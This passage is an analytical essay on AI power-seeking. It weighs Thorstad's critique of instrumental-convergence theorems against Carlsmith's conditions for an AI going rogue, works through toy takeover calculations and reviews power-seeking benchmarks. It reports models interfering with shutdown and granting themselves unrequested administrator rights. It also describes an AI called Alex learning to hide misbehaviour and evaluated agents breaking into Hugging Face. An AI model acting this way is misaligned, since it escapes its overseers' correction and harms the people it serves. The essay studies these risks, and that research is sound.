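Defenders would do better to treat the dream states as alike and count only differences that matter to the agent. Many goals give an agent a reason to care whether it gets a workshop or a garden, but hardly any give it a reason to prefer one imaginary sheep to another. If all 98 dream states count as one outcome, two thirds of the arrangements favour the rooms, as they did before Dreamland was added. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem allows this kind of count, as in the earlier example where rewards depended only on colour.

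Thorstad can reply that this makes a substantive assumption about how the agent values things. If the agent also values the workshop and the garden equally, the share falls to a half. He is right, and the theorem doesn't determine which description fits a real machine. But some descriptions are still better than others, and the one that treats the 98 sheep as different is a poor one.

In the model, nobody can disturb a machine in Dreamland, but on a real computer someone can cut the electricity. A machine that wanted to stay in Dreamland for ever would then have a reason to protect its hardware from people, which is the behaviour that this easy fix was supposed to prevent.

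### Goals an agent could have had

The theorem compares an agent's reward function with rearranged versions of it. Thorstad objects that the rearranged versions are little help in predicting what the agent will do. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in a room on the left at 2 each, and two states in a room on the right at 1 each. The agent would go right if the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right were swapped, but it shuts down because it acts on the values it actually has.

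The theorem could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts this, and uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only a quarter of the ways to rearrange these values put helping first. If he thought of 96 more crimes, the share would fall to one in a hundred, but the lady would be no less safe with him, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning, not from a random choice among the rearrangements.

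He thinks the same could hold for a superintelligent machine. He writes that it could still reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect.

For this reason, the share can't be read directly as a probability. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point with a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, since the manufacturer chose the arrangement. Carlsmith adds that the worry about AI is that developers may not be able to choose its motivations this well. He calls whether they can an open empirical question.

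Seen this way, the count measures how precise the choice has to be. Picking one arrangement in a million takes about as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers. Training a large model involves vastly more information than that, so the number alone is no cause for alarm. But the information helps only if some of it bears on the choice. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem none of it does, because any set of rewards compatible with training can be combined with any rewards outside training. Developers also can't test a machine the way carmakers test-drive a car before selling it, because they can't safely check what it does when it really could take over the world.

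Turner and Tadepalli offer defenders another way to link rearranged rewards to real agents. They speculate that training an agent with different reward settings would give it different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they prove and needs its own argument.

Part of his own evidence that machines learn better values is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He asked it to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and, in his view, gave the correct moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about which plans a more capable system would carry out, because a system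 could describe the right choice and still not make it.

### When seizing power pays

Carlsmith came to share part of Thorstad's complaint. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he writes that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so himself in some earlier work. To tell whether a machine would seek power, you have to look at everything it wants and everything it could do instead, not just show that one part of its motivation gives it some reason to seek power.

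Carlsmith sets out three kinds of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways its designers didn't intend. The first kind concerns agency. The AI must make plans, act on them, stick to them for long enough, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI that only has to finish some code in ten minutes may have no time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these conditions, or something close to them, because good artificial employees would meet them.

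The remaining conditions concern incentives, and here he finds the case much less clear. Seizing power must be better, by the AI's own standards, than the best thing it could do without going rogue. He illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her decision depends on her chance of success, which he puts at about a half, and on four attitudes:

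- *Satisfaction* is how happy she is to carry on with her job.
- *Ambition* is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she'd have to spend it abroad under a false name.
- *Inhibition* is how much she minds the lying and stealing.
- *Failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid getting caught or otherwise failing.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but for an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, it could look like this. She steals if

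q × (ambition − inhibition) + (1 − q) × (value of failure) > satisfaction,

where q is her chance of success. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, the lying and stealing cost her 15, failure is worth 0 and her job is worth 60. An even chance gives 42.5, so she stays honest. She would steal if her chance were above about 71 per cent. If she minded stealing at 45 instead of 15, even certain success would bring only 55, and no odds would tempt her. This is Thorstad's position at the bank.

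The formula also shows that there are many ways to prevent a theft. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which changes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which changes what it can do. He thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes, such as an AI so well-meaning that we could trust it with any power, or safeguards so strong that its motives don't matter. Societies mostly prevent crime with both kinds of control, by teaching children that it's wrong and making it hard to get away with.

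### Two machines that start alike

A hypothetical example shows how these factors determine how much power an agent seeks. Two machines each control 1 of the world's 1,000 units of resources. Each can increase its holdings to 10 units, then 100, then all 1,000. The task machine has one job, and more resources make it more likely to succeed. Its utility is 100 times its chance of success. The growth machine's goal is to have as much of something as possible, and it gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of resources.

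| Resources held | Task machine's utility | Gain from the last step | Growth machine's utility | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | – | 1 | – |
| 10 | 99 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99.99 | 0.09 | 1,000 | 900 |

Both machines gain 9 units from the first step, and as perfect maximisers both would give up as much as 9 units to take it. Compared with the step before, each later step adds a tenth as much for the task machine, whose goal *saturates*, and ten times as much for the growth machine.

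Now suppose that a failed step leads to shutdown, which is worth 0 to both, or that the machines dislike harming people. They stop at these points:

| Circumstances | Task machine stops at | Growth machine stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is free and safe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each step has a 1% risk of failure | 10 | 1,000 |
| Each step has a 50% risk of failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm to people costs 2 units of utility per step | 10 | 1,000 |
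| Harm to people costs 2 units of utility for every unit of resources taken | 1 | 1 |

A saturating goal does not limit how much power an agent seeks when gaining power has no drawbacks or risks. The task machine then takes over the world for an extra 0.09. But a small risk or a slight dislike of harming people is enough to stop it early, because it already has much to lose and little to gain. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Bostrom's paperclip example in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI that wanted only the single paperclip it already had would find takeover less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance that someone would destroy the paperclip.

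The growth machine is much harder to stop. It would take each step as long as the risk was below 90 per cent, and a fixed penalty for harm makes no difference because the gains soon far exceed it. Thorstad calls this pattern *rapid swamping*. An agent may weigh the disempowerment of humanity heavily against an action, but value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm.

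In the last row of the table, the growth machine doesn't take even the first step, because the harm it counts grows in proportion to what it takes. If it counted the harm at half a unit rather than 2, it would take everything. Thorstad uses his other term, *catastrophic underweighting*, for an agent that gives human disempowerment far too little weight. He stresses that a machine can be misaligned less severely than this, for example by slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea.

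Thorstad writes that no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the catastrophic claim requires. In one example, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad says a language model could explain why that would be a mistake. This is a fair point about the limits of such examples, although an agent in a small game couldn't have shown a willingness to disempower humanity.

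A competing value doesn't have to be a moral one. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but would require a month away from home, hacking and building infrastructure. They would probably stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

### Cheap and safe power

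The task machine takes the last step, to complete control, only if its risk of failure is below about 0.09 per cent. According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover gets its force from the assumption that the risk is this small. In that argument, a superintelligent machine can take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

That assumption removes most of the terms from the employee's calculation. Failure hardly matters, because the machine is almost certain to succeed. Inhibitions matter less too, because a machine that won't lie can look for a route that involves no lying, or at least nothing it recognises as lying. Control of the world then only has to be worth slightly more to the machine than its best alternative, so, as Carlsmith says, only a very weak form of instrumental convergence is needed. A theorem about tiny gains could therefore still be frightening,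 but it stops being so once takeover becomes risky.

He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI capabilities improved extremely quickly. Developers could use the slightly weaker AIs that already existed to strengthen computer security and watch the new one. They might also block more routes than the classic argument allows, by giving a machine inhibitions against lying, hacking, manipulating people and doing anything the developers would disapprove of at the time.

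Even if an AI could take over easily, the result would have to be worth having. Carlsmith points out that you might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but you wouldn't want to take it if the only way to do so was to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland.

The alternatives to takeover matter just as much. A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that an AI could sell its labour and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips without fighting a war it might lose. If trade would safely bring the growth machine 500 units, it would try to seize all 1,000 only if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. If trade would bring it only 1 unit, it would break even with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The commenter added that takeover's advantage over compromise may also shrink as takeover becomes easier. Another commenter expected AIs to place almost no value on the peaceful alternatives,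 because their values would overlap so little with ours.

That disagreement matters even for machines with modest goals. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recounts a scenario in which an AI called Alex takes over even though its drives, such as reward, approval and continued existence, take little to satisfy. Its developers punish the misbehaviour they catch, which selects for versions of Alex that hide it better, until the developers see none. In the comparison above, the task machine was cautious because it started with a utility of 90. If its developers kept it at 30, it would accept a risk of up to 70 per cent to reach 99. It would still have little reason to seek more than 10 units of resources, unless people remained able to take those away.

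Several machines might be able to seize power together even if none could do so alone, and Carlsmith thinks vulnerability to a joint takeover will be much harder to avoid. If ten machines with different goals split the world equally, each gets 100 units. Compared with taking everything, the growth machine loses nine tenths of the resources, while the task machine's utility falls by only 0.09, so a saturating goal makes a machine more willing to join a conspiracy. But it also makes the machine more willing to make a deal with people, since 10 units from them would bring its utility to within 1 of the maximum. Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts a joint takeover has to explain why the machines would choose to divide the world among themselves rather than accept a deal that left people with a real share of power.

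## Measuring how strongly AI systems seek power

Carlsmith's method for predicting whether an AI system would seize power requires knowing how much it would gain and what it would give up. The examples above use invented numbers for these quantities. Researchers have computed them for simulated agents and have also tested language models, but most of the tests count how often a model seeks power, and very few measure what it would give up to get it.

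### POWER in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) computed POWER for every position in a 31-cell maze, using rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER is Turner's measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. An agent that hardly looks ahead (γ = 0.01) has the most POWER at junctions, where it can reach several cells in one step. An agent that looks far ahead (γ = 0.99) has the most near the centre of the maze, where no cell is very far away.

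Harris and Suo then put two agents in the maze, H for a human and A for a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of its goals while A moves at random. They then freeze H's policies and let A learn the best response to them, because they assume an AI would learn much faster than a person. The agents have unrelated goals and can pass through each other, but each agent's reward depends on where both of them are, so A's moves still affect H.

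With γ = 0.1, H has a POWER of 0.680 in one position when A is in a corridor. If A is at a junction instead, where it has more places to go, H's POWER in the same position falls to 0.653. Averaged over goals, H therefore gains only 0.027 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, from A being in the corridor. Because H discounts future rewards so heavily, its total future advantage is 0.027 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.003 units of reward.

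Harris and Suo also found a correlation of about −0.54 between H's POWER and A's over all 961 combinations of positions, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. With γ = 0.99, the correlation was −0.32. It became more negative, at −0.45, when they stopped these patient agents from sharing a cell, because A could then trap H in a dead-end corridor. A has the most POWER when it is two steps away from the place where it could trap H. Harris explained in a discussion that A values being able to trap H, but that doing so would restrict A's own options.

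The correlation of −0.54 measures how consistently the agents' interests conflict, but not how much either would gain by winning or give up to win. It would be the same if every difference in POWER were a hundred times smaller. Harris and Suo present their results as examples from hundreds of experiments, not as a systematic study, and the agents in them are optimal by construction (apart from H, which never adapts to A).

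### Power and points in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, tests agents that have learned to play. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. Labels show how many points each choice earns, whom it harms and how much power it involves. Power here means the ability to influence the world. An agent's score adds up its physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence over a whole game, so it measures extent. (The total also depends on how one scales these four things, since there is no natural way to add money to social influence.)

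Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several agents on ten of the games:

| Agent | Game points | Power (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm and power | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered during play | 15.6 | 96 |
| Language model (Llama 2, 7B) | 12.8 | 101 |

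The agent trained for points had 64 per cent more power than the random one, although nobody rewarded it for power. The agent with the penalty had only a tenth of that excess, yet it lost only 2 points out of nearly 30. Most of the extra power therefore can't have been worth more than about 2 points to the first agent.

The fourth agent lost 14 points for a similar reduction in power. Its figures are averages over several versions, each steered away from a different kind of behaviour. The number of points an agent loses when restrained depends on how the designers restrain it, so the smallest loss is the best guide to what the power was worth. None of these figures measures how many points an agent would choose to give up for power, because the designers set the penalty and the steering. To measure that, they would have to raise the number of points an agent loses for each unit of power until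 it stopped taking any.

The language model earned hardly more points than the random agent, so it probably wasn't good enough at the games to gain power even if it was inclined to. Its low power score is therefore not evidence of restraint. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4, but Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with this much weaker open model to make their results easier to reproduce.

### Counting power-seeking in language models

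Tests of language models mostly count how often the models choose something that looks like power-seeking. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews this work. Using questionnaires, Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. In later tests, some models that could use tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while they had a task to finish. The paper's own test makes a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", but the paper cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

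InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios that test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and avoiding monitoring. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used it to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes the results. In one addition, he told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and keep control of the resources it needed. In the other, he told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. He tested six versions of Qwen3, an open model, and had another language model judge one answer per prompt. "Base" versions have had no training to follow instructions, and "Thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.

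| Qwen3 version | Power-seeking encouraged | Power-seeking discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

These figures are shares of scenarios rather than of reward functions, so they don't test the fractions in the theorems. They also depend more on the prompt than on the model. The 82 per cent partly measures obedience, since the model had just read an instruction to keep control of resources.

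Hoscilowicz notes in the abstract that the larger Instruct model had a lower rate than the smaller one when the prompt discouraged power-seeking. The rates, 2.82% and 4.23%, match 2 and 3 answers out of 71 (although the set has 76 scenarios), so the difference may be a single answer. He warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points and relies only on the large ones.

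A sentence or two of instruction is enough to change these models' answers, which shows that they do what the prompt tells them. It doesn't show what they would give up to keep power if the prompt left the choice to them, because they lost nothing measurable by following the instruction.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked at actions instead of written answers. They had seven frontier models administer a sandboxed Linux computer, with ordinary tasks such as creating an account that can only read certain files. A model that also gave itself administrator rights nobody had asked for would count as seeking power. In some conditions, the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, or a warning that people would look for shortcuts.

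Azarm and colleagues used language models to judge logs from 2,800 tasks for power-seeking. These judges flagged too much, so the researchers adjusted the verdicts using human labels. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges caught every case, so they can recognise blatant power-seeking, but a model that concealed it might be harder to catch.

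The low rates are reassuring about routine work. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would have to gain before it took extra power, because Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that a model could complete without it. A model might leave spare administrator rights alone when they'd make little difference and still take them when its whole task depended on them. Each conversation covered ten tasks in a row, so the 2,800 tasks came from only 280 separate conversations.

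The rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues put resisting changes to one's goals and exploiting loopholes in how a task was specified in separate categories from power-seeking, and found that models did both more often. But preserving one's goals is on Bostrom's list of convergent means, so someone testing his claim might well include it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows what the agents did given whatever they had to give up to do it, but not the most they would have given up.

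### Exchange rates

Economists infer how much people value things from what they'll trade for them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

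Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as a means to something else. They described 20 situations, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states with some probability. In larger models, the value placed on a starting state more closely matched the value placed on the final states it was likely to lead to. This is some evidence for the kind of reasoning the theorems assume, although the test measured answers to questions, not behaviour.

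To get exchange rates, they fitted a curve for the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where a and b differ from good to good. They then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly.

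They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities, but didn't calculate an exchange rate for power. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Most of the larger models disfavoured power gained by coercion. Like the correlations in the maze, these results show whether models favour power but not how much they would give up for it, since a model might prefer more power to less in every comparison and still exchange all of it for something trivial.

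The same method could produce an exchange rate for power, but the rate would depend on the shape of the utility curve. Suppose the utility of controlling N data centres is 2 × ln(N) and the utility of curing N patients is ln(N). Then 10 data centres are worth 100 cures, and 100 data centres are worth 10,000. The curve for data centres never levels off, which implies that the model would always choose more of them over fewer, like the growth machine in the earlier example. But the formula alone would produce that result, so it would be evidence about the model only if the questions covered amounts large enough to show whether the utility levels off.

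Models' choices also don't always match their stated preferences. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Finding where the choice switches

A direct test of how strongly a model seeks power would offer it a fixed amount of power, such as access to extra computers, and vary how much it must give up to keep that access. The model would usually keep the access if it had to give up little, and usually let it go if it had to give up a lot. The strength of its power-seeking would be measured by the amount at which it keeps the access half the time.

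Varying the cost matters because real models don't always answer the same way. Suppose a model gains g from the access and has to give up c, and it chooses like the noisy Pac-Man in Turner and Tadepalli's theory. The chance that it keeps the access is then

1/(1 + e^(−(g − c)/T)),

where T is again the amount of noise. When c equals g this is exactly one half, whatever T is. So the switching point reveals the gain even for a noisy chooser, but the rate at any single cost may not:

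| Cost | g = 20, T = 2 | g = 20, T = 10 | g = 12, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 73% | 73% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 30 | 1% | 27% | practically 0% |

A researcher who tested only a sacrifice of 10 would think the last two models were alike, although one would give up to 20 and the other only up to 12. The first two would look different, although both would give up the same amount. Most of the studies above count choices in this way, using a single sacrifice whose size nobody measured.

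The switching point also has to stay about the same when the options are reworded. If a model gives up 20 points for "access to more computers" but only 2 for "additional server capacity", the test has measured its reaction to the phrase. The researcher should also reverse the order of the options and replace points with something else the model can give up, such as money or accuracy on the task. Finally, the researcher should offer access that does nothing, because a model that gives up just as much for that isn't responding to power.

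Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of test with money. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months, and found the delayed sum at which the choice switched. They excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis.

Researchers have only partly measured how strongly AI systems seek power. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they choose 1, 2 or 3, receive that many points, and are told to get as many points as they can. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brings a penalty, which is less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version there is no penalty, and choosing 2 brings free time. They varied the severity from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at each level, for 26,400 answers in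 all.

Of the 48 combinations of a model and a version of the game, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between severity and choice. Only 15 had a switching point within the range tested, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Mikaelson and colleagues count just 5 combinations as meaningfully coherent (the percentage in their introduction corresponds to 4). These results are much less orderly than those in "Utility Engineering", perhaps because a model can rank outcomes consistently without weighing them against points in a game.

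The models' switching points also don't quite measure how much a model would give up to avoid a penalty, because only the severity varies. Avoiding the penalty always means giving up at least one point, since the best alternative to 3 is 2. If a model switches at severity 6, then avoiding a shutdown of that severity is worth about one point to it, but we don't learn what it would give up to avoid a worse one. We learn even less from a model that never switches. If it always chooses 3, avoiding the penalty is worth less than a point to it, and if it never chooses 3, avoiding the penalty may be worth any amount above a point. Nobody knows how much a point in an imaginary game matters to a language model, if it matters at all.

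Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid these penalties for instrumental reasons. A model that avoids shutdown only to collect more points should not try to avoid it after the last round, so they compared games in which the round was the last with games in which more rounds followed. The results were paradoxical and didn't match how a purely strategic player would behave. So even when a model gives something up to avoid shutdown, it may not be doing so for the reason the theorems describe.

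*PropensityBench* (2025) varies how much a model needs power by raising the pressure on it in graded steps, for example by cutting its remaining processing power from at least 95 per cent to less than 1 per cent, or by shortening a deadline from more than six months to less than an hour. If the test also varied how many points the model had to give up to gain power, it would show how the number the model is willing to give up changes with its need. A model might give up 2 points for more processing power when it has plenty, but 50 when it has almost none left.
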